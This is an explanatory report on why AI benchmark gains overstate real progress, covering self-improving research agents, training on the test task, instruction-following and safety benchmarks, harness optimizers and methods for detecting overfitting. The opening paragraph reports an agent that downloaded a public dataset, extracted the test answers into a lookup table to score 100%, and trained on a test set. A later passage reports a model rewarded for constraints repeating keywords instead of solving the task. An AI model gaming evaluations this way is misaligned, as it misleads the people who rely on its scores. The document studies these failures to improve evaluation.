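On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent downloaded the original dataset from the internet, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table. It scored 100%, against a previous best of 78%. On a language task, it trained on a public validation set that AIRS-Bench used as its test set. In the six clean cases, it won by combining known techniques. Hiding the labels on the agent's computer would not have prevented the downloads.

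### An agent that rewrites agents

A company can also have a research agent work on the code of another research agent. Weco AI, a start-up that develops research agents, published such an experiment in September 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two nested loops.

In the inner loop, an agent works on a set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget for each. It sees a public score for every solution and submits the one it prefers. The system then scores the submitted solutions on private data and averages the results into a single grade. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the inner agent, along with their grades, and rewrites the best version's harness. The system keeps the rewrite if it gets a higher grade.

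In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. The system accepted seven of them, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

The private data did filter out some false progress. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best version on the public score, so a loop that relied on public scores would have accepted them.

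But the search uses the private grade 100 times, and so optimizes for it. Although the inner agent never sees the grade, the outer agent reads every grade before proposing the next version, and the system keeps the version with the highest one. The private data are therefore an ordinary validation set for the outer loop, and the best of 100 grades will tend to be too high. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs. If chance alone gave the grades a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 100 equally good agents would score about 0.025 too high, which is a third of the reported gain.

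Srikanth and colleagues point out that a falsely accepted rewrite does lasting damage because all later proposals build on it. At least five of the rejected rewrites were meant to protect the inner agent from the optimizer's curse, for example by having it submit the second-best solution. The final version penalizes unusually high scores for the same reason, but when the researchers replayed it, they found that the penalty had never changed which solution the agent picked.

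The final version of the rewritten agent also includes a patch to the grading. On one task, a single failed test case had crashed the scoring of all the others, and the patch prevents this. The repair was legitimate, but it could have raised the grade without making the agent better at research.

For these reasons, the results on four outside benchmarks, none of which had influenced the search, are more informative than the rise in the grade. The four are MLE-bench, FML-bench, ALE-Bench (optimization problems from programming contests), and a task based on WeatherBench 2 (improving a physics-based weather model). Srikanth and colleagues tested the starting agent, the versions from steps 47 and 85, and Weco's production agent. Higher scores are better, and the table includes standard errors.

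| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| Step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| Step 85 (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Weco's production agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The agent from step 47 beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, by at least 2.6 standard errors each time. The first five rewrites therefore produced a real improvement, which carried over even to weather forecasting, a task not used in the search.

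The evidence for the last two rewrites is weaker. The final version was the best on only two of the four benchmarks. It was clearly better on ALE-Bench, but its lead over step 47 on FML-bench was far too small to be meaningful. Luck may explain part of the later gains in the grade, but the last rewrites may also have suited contest problems better than the other tasks.

The gains also depended on the language model. The search used Google's Gemini 3 Flash for the inner agent. With Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5, the final harness scored within one standard error of the starting harness on MLE-bench.

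Weco has a commercial interest in showing that its agents can improve themselves. It also supplied the human-built agent used for comparison. That agent did no better on ALE-Bench than the stripped-down starting agent, so beating it there was not a demanding test. FML-bench is not fully independent, since one of its authors works at Weco and co-wrote the AIDE² study. The outside tests cover only one of the three runs, the one that accepted the most rewrites. None of this would account for the improvement over the starting agent, but another group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of that improvement.

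### What more compute would change

Agents' scores have been most likely to mislead when the agents calculated the scores themselves or could read the validation examples. Small or noisy validation sets can also produce misleading scores, even when neither is true. Some of these risks grow much faster than others as the search gets longer.

When the best version is picked by its score, luck inflates that score, but the inflation grows only slowly with the number of versions. Scoring bugs matter more as the search gets longer, because a rare bug becomes almost certain to appear eventually, and one false perfect score can decide which version is picked. Access to the examples can ruin a score at any scale, since an agent needs only one training run on the validation set. Extra compute mainly gives the agent more chances to find the data.

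Adaptive overfitting could grow fastest, because in the worst case the bias from $k$ attempts increases like $\sqrt{k}$. Agents may drift towards this worst case by accident. AIRA2 often finished by combining several models, and in one image competition it searched over the combination weights. An agent that tuned thousands of such weights on a small validation set would be doing something close to the majority-vote attack.

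None of these studies ran long enough to find out. Zou and colleagues stopped after 100 steps, and the one-bit experiments after 50 attempts. Bertran and colleagues' longest searches lasted several hundred rounds and used thousands of validation examples. AIRA2 ran for three days on eight GPUs. The Kaggle contests with more than 24,000 submissions received them from many separate teams, whereas a group of agents could make that many attempts on a few hundred questions and pool every result.

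## When does a real gain on a benchmark fail to carry over?

A search can avoid any overfitting to its test questions and still produce a system that is hardly more useful than before. Suppose a benchmark tests how well an assistant answers customers' emails, but all its questions are about refunds and deliveries, which make up only 30% of the emails a company receives. A team improves the assistant's answers on these two subjects and changes nothing else.

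| Percent correct | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused test set (refunds and deliveries) | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Fresh test set (refunds and deliveries) | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| All customers' emails | 60 | 66 | 6 |

There is no reuse gap, because the assistant has really improved at questions about refunds and deliveries. New questions on these subjects, however many, would only confirm the score of 80%. The team can find the 14-point transfer gap only by testing the assistant on other emails.

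More generally, suppose that a share $s$ of users' tasks resembles the benchmark. If the system gains $g$ points on those tasks and $h$ points on the rest, users gain $sg + (1-s)h$, so the transfer gap is

$$g - \bigl[sg + (1-s)h\bigr] = (1-s)(g-h)$$

The gap between the benchmark gain and the real gain is large when the benchmark covers little of the real work, and larger still when the changes hurt performance on the rest. If the assistant's success rate on all other emails had dropped by 10 points, its overall success rate for customers would have fallen by 1 point, despite the 20-point gain on the benchmark.

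### Training on the test task

Developers of language models usually know which benchmarks people will use to judge a new model, and many prepare for them. Some add question-and-answer data to the model's first round of training. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 compared different mixtures of training data by their benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call all such practices "training on the test task". They say it isn't malpractice, unlike training on the test questions themselves, but argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

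Researchers tested 56 base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) on GSM8k's maths problems and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computing power by an average of 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8k.

The researchers then trained every model further on the same data before testing it again, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8k. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little. The remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant on either benchmark.

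As a check, the researchers gave the practice to only some of the older models. These models gained a lead over the unpractised ones similar to that of the newer models. The practised models' lead disappeared when both groups received further practice.

Contamination may also have contributed to the newer models' advantage, but another experiment makes it unlikely to have been the main cause. MMLU lists four answers and asks the model to pick one. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, testers normally don't show the model the options. They compare the probabilities the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark under this method. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers scored it by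 the other method. The newer models were apparently better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing much more, and a fresh set of MMLU questions would have shown the same misleading lead.

Years of reusing a test set have changed little in how models rank on older benchmarks, but training on the test task changes the rankings considerably. After this extra training, models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56 on GSM8k and 4.8 on MMLU, and one moved by 21. The apparent progress since November 2023 in how well models perform for a given amount of computing shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

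The newer models' gains can still be useful. Someone who wants help with school maths benefits from a model already trained on it, and few users will fine-tune a model on 600,000 problems. Newer models also tend to be smaller for the same training compute, which makes them cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B, for example, roughly matched Llama 2 70B. The correction also requires suitable training data, which may not exist or may belong to a competitor.

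### Twenty-five kinds of instruction

IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions that a short program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. It uses only 25 types of constraint, and developers often generate training data for it. The Nemotron-4 340B technical report describes combining artificial requests with constraints from IFEval's list. By 2025, even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80%.

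*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark with 58 new constraints. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. The researchers conclude that most models had overfitted IFEval's constraints. But they deliberately chose difficult constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, so we can't tell from the lower scores how much of the drop is a failure to transfer.

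The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models, rewarding a model whenever its answer satisfied the constraints. In one test, they trained models on the same types of constraint as the benchmark but with different numbers. For example, a model might be trained to stay within 20 to 40 sentences and then tested on limits of 1 to 20. These models consistently scored lower than those trained on the benchmark's own range, so even a small change in the task lost some of the gain.

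Training on more varied constraints carried over better. The researchers wrote another 29 constraints for training, none of which appear in IFBench, and combined them with IFEval's 25. A version of the 8-billion-parameter model Tülu 3 trained on the combined set improved on both benchmarks. However, its answers became worse as measured by AlpacaEval 2 (last column), which uses a language model to judge their general quality.

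| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded for satisfying constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Also rewarded for general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

In an extreme case, the model was asked to find the price that would maximize a flower shop's profit and to include certain keywords in its answer. It ignored the problem and repeated the keywords in bold. Adding a reward for general quality recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2 but erased most of the gain on IFBench.

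Scores on IFBench have risen since then. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), which created the benchmark, reported a top score of 82.9%, by Grok 4.20. The ranking still differed from that of Artificial Analysis's broader index of model ability. Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of the index but scored below 59% on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis explained that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of training for coding and tool use. IFBench's constraints are now public too, so developers can train models for them as they did for IFEval.

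### Climbing one safety benchmark or several

Research agents can produce large gains that don't carry over even when nobody lets them see a test question. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods that make small language models safer. An agent knew which benchmarks it had to improve and saw its scores on them, but not their test examples. A separate program measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved:

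$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{untrained model's score}}{1 - \text{untrained model's score}}$$

A value of 100% means a perfect score, and a negative value means that training made the model worse.

One team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that a model is processing. The agents saw their score on only one benchmark, Open Prompt Injection, where their best method closed 70.9% of the gap. The same method widened the gap by 11.9% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and closed 2.0% of it on a third.

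The researchers repeated the experiment with three benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful requests. A separate team of eight agents tried to raise the score on each benchmark, and together the three teams trained and scored 453 methods.

| Benchmark climbed | Gap closed by the median agent's best method | Team winner's average change on three unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% | within 3 points of zero |
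| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | within 3 points of zero |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | within 3 points of zero |

For each winner, the score rose on one unseen benchmark and fell on the other two.

A benchmark of harmful requests also gives a high score to a model that refuses nearly everything, so the researchers rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. In the worst case, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests; the required minimum was 58%. An agent that selected methods only by their benchmark score would have chosen one of the rejected ones.

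In the main experiments, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once for each of ten safety problems. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which rewards balanced improvement. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third has an ordinary average of 53%, but a geometric mean of zero. For all ten problems, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen.

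The contrast is good evidence that climbing several benchmarks helps, but not of how much. The result for all ten problems establishes only some improvement on the unseen benchmark. The prompt-injection comparison also rests on a single team, and with the three refusal benchmarks, the outcome depends on which one the agents climb.

Even with several benchmarks, later gains in score may bring little improvement outside them. For two of the problems, Chen and colleagues took methods from different places in the ranking and tested the trained models with Petri, a tool in which another AI holds longer conversations with a model and looks for bad behaviour. Lower Petri scores indicate safer behaviour.

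| Method tested | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking already achieved nearly all the improvement. The lowest-ranked deception method had a positive benchmark score but made the model significantly worse in Petri's conversations. Chen and colleagues tested too few methods to tell whether further gains had stopped carrying over or were just too small to detect. The small models may also have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn.

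### Do improved harnesses work on new tasks?

Developers increasingly use AI to improve an agent's harness while leaving its language model unchanged. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested three such tools on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent solves by typing commands. GEPA rewrites the agent's prompt. Meta Harness, a method from *Meta-Harness* (2026), edits the agent's code. RELAI-VCL, a product of the researchers' own company, can change both and rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve.

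Each tool first improved the same agent on 12 hard tasks. The researchers then added 10 new tasks and tested the agents on all 22 before letting the tools use the new ones. Finally, each tool continued its search on the full set. The column for new tasks comes from subtracting the results on the first 12 tasks from the published combined scores for all 22, and its figure for RELAI-VCL matches the 65% the researchers report.

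| Tool | First 12 tasks | 10 new tasks | All 22, before second search | All 22, after second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 50% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 35% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 70% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 65% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

GEPA improved the agent by 8 points on the tasks it had practised, but the agent then did slightly worse than the original on the full set, with 24 successes instead of 25 in 44 attempts (two per task). On the new tasks alone, it had 7 successes instead of 10 in 20 attempts, a difference that could easily be chance.

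The prompt is better evidence of what went wrong. GEPA had expanded it from 5 lines to 103, including advice for three particular tasks, with their names, file paths and error messages. This advice is little help on other tasks. After the second search, the prompt had 195 lines and advice for two more tasks, one from the first 12 and one from the new 10. GEPA's final score of 72.7% is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would do on tasks it hadn't practised.

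Meta Harness gained the least at first, but its agent did best on the new tasks, with one more success than RELAI-VCL's. Meta Harness had made general repairs, such as detecting more reliably when a command had finished. Its second search found nothing better, and the score fell.

The new tasks came from the same benchmark, so GEPA's poor result on them is closer to a reuse gap than to a transfer gap. A harness can do well on new tasks from the same benchmark and still be less useful elsewhere. RELAI-VCL taught its agent to look for the scripts that check a task before it declares the task finished. This may help on many benchmark tasks, but most real jobs don't come with such a script.

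Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who had no product in the comparison, found no gain on new tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, they ran a similar search on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, used 10 others to choose a harness and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the search. They also found that a search can look successful just because it gives the agent several tries at each task. When the agent could check its answers against the tests, picking a successful attempt out of five with the original harness raised the average score from 67.6% to 82.0%, while five rounds of improving the harness raised it only to 69.7%.

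Other searches have produced gains that carried over, at least in part. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a harness that an automated search developed with GPT-5.4. When the researchers used it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the score rose by 8 points on the tasks used in the search and by 3.4 points on others. In *MemoHarness* (2026), improvements carried over to some unrelated benchmarks but not all, and carried over best when the search used long tasks with many tools. The rewritten agents in the AIDE² study also scored higher on outside benchmarks.

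In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) had models improve their own harness on five benchmarks at once. With the two stronger models, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scores on new tasks from these benchmarks rose by about 5 points. GLM-5.3-Flash gained less than 2 points, and GPT-5.6 Luna ended up below its starting score. GPT-5.6 Sol's harness raised scores on five outside benchmarks by an average of 12.5 points, but most of this came from one benchmark, and scores on the other four hardly changed. The starting harness was 49 lines long and couldn't shorten long outputs or recover from errors. Fixing such basic faults should help on many kinds of task, so these gains may not be typical of a search that starts from a good harness.

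### Training on the Arena's conversations

The dispute over Chatbot Arena was mainly about companies testing private versions of their models, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* also includes an experiment on training with the site's data. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of the training data that came from the Arena. They then had GPT-4o compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

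| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

"The Leaderboard Illusion" concludes that the gains are specific to Chatbot Arena and don't carry over more broadly. The first claim is more convincing than the second. The only outside benchmark was MMLU, which tests knowledge, and a model can learn to write clearer and more helpful answers without knowing more facts. Tests of coding or writing would have been more informative.

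Arena objects that ArenaHard is "not representative of Chatbot Arena". The researchers chose it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's, but that correlation describes models in general and may not hold for one trained specifically on Arena conversations. Human voters might not rate the changes as highly as GPT-4o did. The experiment is strong evidence that the data help with prompts like the Arena's, but it can't be used to predict how many rating points a company would gain.

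Part of the benefit on the real site could come from repeated prompts. In one sample of the Arena's traffic, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A model trained on December's conversations would therefore be tested in January on some prompts from its training data.

### When is it legitimate to aim at a benchmark?

In its reply, Arena argued that any sizeable gain in its ratings "has to come from substantial model improvements". The argument is sound for a company whose users resemble Arena's voters. In the formula at the start of this section, $s$ is then close to 1, so almost all of the gain carries over. The same is true of a maths tutor trained on problems like those in GSM8k.

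A real gain on a benchmark can fail to carry over when the training that produced it makes the model worse at other tasks. Suppose that training for a benchmark adds 20 points on tasks of that kind and lowers scores by 5 points on everything else. Users are then worse off overall if fewer than 20% of their tasks resemble the benchmark. A company that tests only what it trained for will not see the loss.

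The argument is even weaker for security, because attackers, unlike ordinary users, change their requests to avoid what a model is good at. If a model has learned to resist only the attacks in one benchmark, attackers can switch to others, so the share of real attacks that resemble the benchmark may shrink once the model is in use. A company therefore can't justify optimizing for a single prompt-injection benchmark just because its attacks are realistic.

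Legitimate training can also make a comparison unfair if only some developers do it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organizers didn't ban such training, and other athletes took it up. Giving every model the same practice similarly makes the comparison fair. But just as a high-altitude race between equally prepared runners doesn't settle who would win at sea level, a fair comparison on one benchmark doesn't settle which model would do better on other tasks.

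## How can developers and benchmark operators detect and limit the effect?

A developer can look for overfitting by comparing two scores that should agree if the system is sound. A gap between them usually has several possible causes, and every comparison misses some problems.

| Comparison | What else could cause a gap | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Old and fresh questions | Contamination, or fresh questions that are harder | Gains that don't carry over to other tasks |
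| Old questions and rewrites of them | Rewrites that changed the difficulty | Selection, and memorised answer options |
| Public and hidden scores | Contamination, or hidden questions of another kind | Leaks that affect both sets |
| Test images and shifted copies of them | Training on the test images | All but very large effects |
| A system and a copy rebuilt from a short summary | A summary that left out something important | Gains of a few points |

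### Comparing gains instead of scores

The imagined team's version 200 scored 78% on the reused questions and 74% on fresh ones, a gap of only about one and a half standard errors. The team can get a more precise result by comparing gains. Version 1 scored 70% on both sets, so version 200 gained 8 points on the reused questions and 4 on the fresh ones, a difference of 4 points.

Both versions benefit from some of the same lucky questions, so subtracting one score from the other removes that shared luck. If their results correlate at 0.8, the excess gain has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so 4 points is 2.2 standard errors. At a correlation of 0.6, the standard error is 2.5 points, and at correlations below about 0.5, this comparison is noisier than the plain gap.

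Comparing gains also helps narrow down the cause. If the fresh questions are slightly harder, both versions lose points, and most of the loss cancels out. If both versions use the same language model, any answers it memorised raise both scores on the old questions, so contamination mostly cancels out too. The remaining difference is evidence of selection. This reasoning fails if the team changed or retrained the model between versions, or if it had already chosen version 1 by its score on the same questions.

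Writing fresh questions is expensive, so some auditors reword the old ones, but this can miss even severe contamination. In *CleanScore* (2026), researchers trained a model on 100 questions from ARC, a multiple-choice test unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. The model answered all 100 correctly, along with 98 of 100 rewrites that kept the original answer options. An audit based on these rewrites would have found a gap of only 2 points, although the training had raised the score by an estimated 49 points. The model had learned to recognise the correct options, and its score fell to 60% when the researchers reworded those too.

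Rewording the benchmark questions, even thoroughly, is a poor way to detect overfitting from selection. A prompt that happens to suit the original questions will probably suit paraphrases of them too, so measuring a reuse gap requires questions with new content.

### What a gap between public and hidden scores shows

Many operators keep some questions hidden and compare scores on them with scores on the public questions. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes a leaderboard for the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles that treated a score as overfitted if the two scores differed by more than 10 points. The public set had 400 tasks and the hidden set had 100, so the difference has a standard error of about 5.6 points for a system that solves half the tasks. With that error, the rule would wrongly flag about 7% of systems that had not overfitted, and would detect a real 5-point gap only about one time in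 five.

The two sets also have to be equally difficult. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the public evaluation tasks in the first ARC-AGI benchmark were generally easier than the private ones, which makes any gap between scores on the two sets hard to interpret.

Ranks can also mislead because the validation and final leaderboards may include different teams. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) follows one entry in a contest to build computer models of cells. The entry placed in the top 8.4% on the validation leaderboard and the top 12.6% on the final test. Most of that drop occurred because many weaker teams never entered the final. Among the 617 teams on both leaderboards, the entry fell from 83rd to 98th.

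Public scores can also stop being informative when too many entries are near the maximum. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes this in a contest for AI agents that handle industrial equipment. On the hidden scenarios, one entry would have ranked above several that had beaten it by 18 points on the public ones. The organisers suggest that the leading teams had suppressed errors common in the public scenarios, such as invented equipment names, and that their fixes caused new errors in the hidden ones. The gap between public and hidden scores could come from overfitting to the few public scenarios (a reuse gap) or from the different mix of errors in the hidden ones (a transfer gap), and the scores alone aren't enough to tell these apart.

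### A detector that needs no new questions

Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, tried to find overfitting using only the original test set. Their method looks at each image that a classifier gets right and tries to make the classifier fail by shifting the image up to five pixels. These shifts create extra errors, so the method gives each error a weight of

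$$h = \frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $n$ is the number of nearby images that the procedure would have shifted onto the misclassified one. If the classifier doesn't depend on the test images, the weighted error rate has the same expected value as the ordinary one. If developers have fitted it to those exact images, it should make unusually few errors on them and more on the shifted copies.

The detector found the expected overfitting on ImageNet's 1.27 million training images, with 99.9994% confidence. It found none on the test images, even after Werpachowski and colleagues combined results from 120 separately trained copies of one network. But it also found none on samples of training images about as large as the test set, which the classifier had certainly overfitted, so the negative result is weak evidence that ImageNet's test set was still sound. The method also assumes that a shifted image is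 as natural as the original, so it can't be used on benchmarks with centred images, such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The short-summary test is another way to check a model that an agent has built, but it would probably miss a gain of a few points.

### Three splits for one project

Since detection is so imprecise, a developer does better to keep some questions out of the search from the start. A project can divide its questions at random into three parts, keeping related questions together:

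1. The search split guides development. The team can test as many versions on it as it likes and read every mistake.
2. The selection split decides between a few finalists, each of which the team tests once.
3. The report split provides the published score. The team opens it once, for the winner and the baseline it wants to beat.

Suppose each split has 1,000 questions and the team has ten equally good finalists that score about 70%, with a correlation of 0.8 between their scores. Picking the highest scorer inflates its score on the selection split by about 1 point. Its score on the report split is unbiased, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 2.8 points. If the team dislikes the result and resumes development, the report split has become another selection split, and the next report needs new questions.

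A program outside the system under test should hold the answers and do the scoring. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gives each research agent eight GPUs and 12 hours to improve a scientific model, but keeps the test data off the agent's machine and lets only the operator run the final evaluation. If a task has no validation set, the agent must decide at the start how to choose its final model. Blocking internet access also matters, because an agent could otherwise download the answers to a public benchmark.

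*GNN-CB* (2026) describes stricter rules for a machine-learning contest on networks of linked data. Human contestants may do five training runs per task to tune their settings. They submit one set of predictions, which the organisers score once on hidden data. Everyone uses the same random seed, so nobody can pick a lucky one. These limits leave little room for overfitting, but they also favour methods that need little tuning.

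If questions are scarce, the selection split is the easiest to shrink, because choosing the final entry on unseen examples made little difference in the AIRA2 experiments.

### How many questions does this take?

Solving the guarantee for a fixed list of $k$ versions for the number of questions gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable error and $\delta$ the chance of exceeding it. For 95% confidence, the requirements are:

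| Largest error | Questions for one version | Questions for 1,000 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 18,400 | 53,000 |
| 2 points | 4,600 | 13,200 |
| 5 points | 740 | 2,100 |
| 10 points | 180 | 530 |

With 500 questions and 1,000 versions, the guaranteed bound on the error is about 10 points. Halving that bound takes four times as many questions, while testing 1,000 versions instead of one takes only about three times as many for the same bound.

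The column for 1,000 versions applies only to versions that the team fixed in advance. The column for one version applies to the winner's score on the report split, even if the team found the winner through a million attempts that each built on the last. A team that can't trust its search scores can therefore get a reliable final score from a fairly small report split.

These guarantees hold for any score. For a system that scores about 70%, the usual normal approximation gives an interval of ±1 point with about 8,100 questions instead of 18,400.

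Comparing two systems can take even fewer questions if both answer the same ones. If each scores 70% and their results have a correlation of 0.8, they disagree on only 8.4% of the questions. The rest don't affect the difference between the scores, so about 3,200 questions are enough to estimate it to within 1 point. If the systems answered separate sets, each would need about 16,000. The approximation gives about 14,000 questions for comparing 1,000 versions with the same baseline, and 35,000 for estimating all 1,000 scores.

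Werpachowski and colleagues also found that pairing helped their detector. When they put separate error bars on its two estimates, they couldn't detect overfitting even on the full training set, but they could when they used the difference for each image. A team that only needs to know whether its new system is better should therefore plan for a paired comparison and not claim a precise score.

### Counting the attempts

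Readers can partly correct a score for selection if they know how many attempts it took. Finance has an established method for this. A strategy's Sharpe ratio is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. An analyst can test thousands of strategies on old market data and report the best one, so Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for the number of trials. It compares the winner with the ratio that the best of $N$ worthless strategies would reach by luck:

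$$SR_0 = m_N\sqrt{V}, \qquad m_N \approx 0.423\, z_{1/N} + 0.577\, z_{1/(eN)}$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, $e$ is about 2.718, and $z_p$ is the value that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability $p$. The factor $m_N$ is the same expected maximum that determines selection bias on a benchmark.

Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied the correction to an AI agent. The agent, based on GPT-4.1, proposed 100 strategies for trading US stocks. Every test went through one program, which logged it automatically, and the log reached 102 trials. The calculation went roughly like this:

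1. Over 2017–2021, the best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for simply holding the stocks.
2. With 102 trials, the best worthless strategy would be expected to reach 1.21.
3. The winner's lead over this threshold is 0.48. A Sharpe ratio measured over five years has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, so the lead is about 1.07 standard errors.
4. This corresponds to a confidence level of 86%, short of the 95% that Gencay required.

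Over the next four years, the strategy's ratio was 0.18, compared with 0.60 for holding the stocks. The strategy's 95% interval runs from about −0.80 to 1.14, so its true ratio is still very uncertain after four more years of data.

The result also depends on how many of the trials were independent. The agent's strategies used only 22 distinct combinations of market indicators. If there were only 22 independent trials, the threshold would fall to about 0.93 and the confidence level would rise to about 96%, enough to pass. Developers should therefore publish results for every version as well as the total, so that others can judge how similar the versions were.

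A short test record raises the threshold more than a large number of trials does. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) logged 545 trials and had 139 days of test data. The threshold was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year, and no strategy came close. Tripling the number of trials would raise it only to about 0.29 per day. On a benchmark, the number of questions plays the same role as the number of days.

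For the imagined team, with 200 versions, 500 questions and a correlation of 0.8, luck alone would put the best version about 2.5 points above the average one, but the team's reuse gap was 4 points. The correction assumes that earlier scores didn't influence later versions, so a team that worked adaptively should treat it as a minimum.

Correcting for the number of trials also doesn't detect leaks. Gencay tested a strategy that used the next day's returns. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the first period and 51.5 in the second, and it passed the corrected test with a confidence level that rounded to 100%. Gencay suggests similar corrections for coding agents, based on how many candidate solutions an agent scores on visible tests, but hasn't tried them outside finance.

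Disclosure is also hard to enforce. A company can test any number of versions on a public benchmark using its own computers, and outsiders have to trust its report of how many it tested. An operator that keeps the questions hidden and runs every test itself has a complete log of the tests and could publish it.

### Submission limits

Operators often limit how many entries a team may submit. The virtual cell contest allowed two validation submissions a day for about five weeks, or nearly 70 in total. Teams that went on to the final made a median of 17. The leaderboard showed each team's latest entry instead of its best, so a lucky score disappeared when the team submitted again.

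Submission limits do little to protect a small test set. In the worst case, the majority-vote attack with 68 submissions would gain almost 12 percentage points on 500 yes/no questions. Ordinary teams gain far less, but an operator can't rely on the limit alone. Teams can also get around it by using several accounts.

Submission limits matter more on the final test. *Grading the Unannotated* (2026) describes a contest in matching text to job skills that allowed each team unlimited validation submissions but only ten test submissions. Even ten submissions can inflate the best result by about 1.5 standard errors if the versions are equally good and their errors are independent. Allowing only one submission avoids this, but a team that uploads a broken file then can't replace it.

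### Final boards opened once

A contest can also score everyone at the same time on questions that nobody has used before. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues argue that such contests should replace fixed benchmarks as the main evidence about generative AI. They recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it over a network. They all worked at Kaggle, which runs such contests.

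The best test designs rule out both contamination and adaptive reuse because the answers don't exist when teams submit. In the protein contest CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins that laboratories had not yet studied, and the organisers scored the entries months later. The Konwinski Prize froze the submitted coding systems for three months, then tested them on software problems reported in the meantime.

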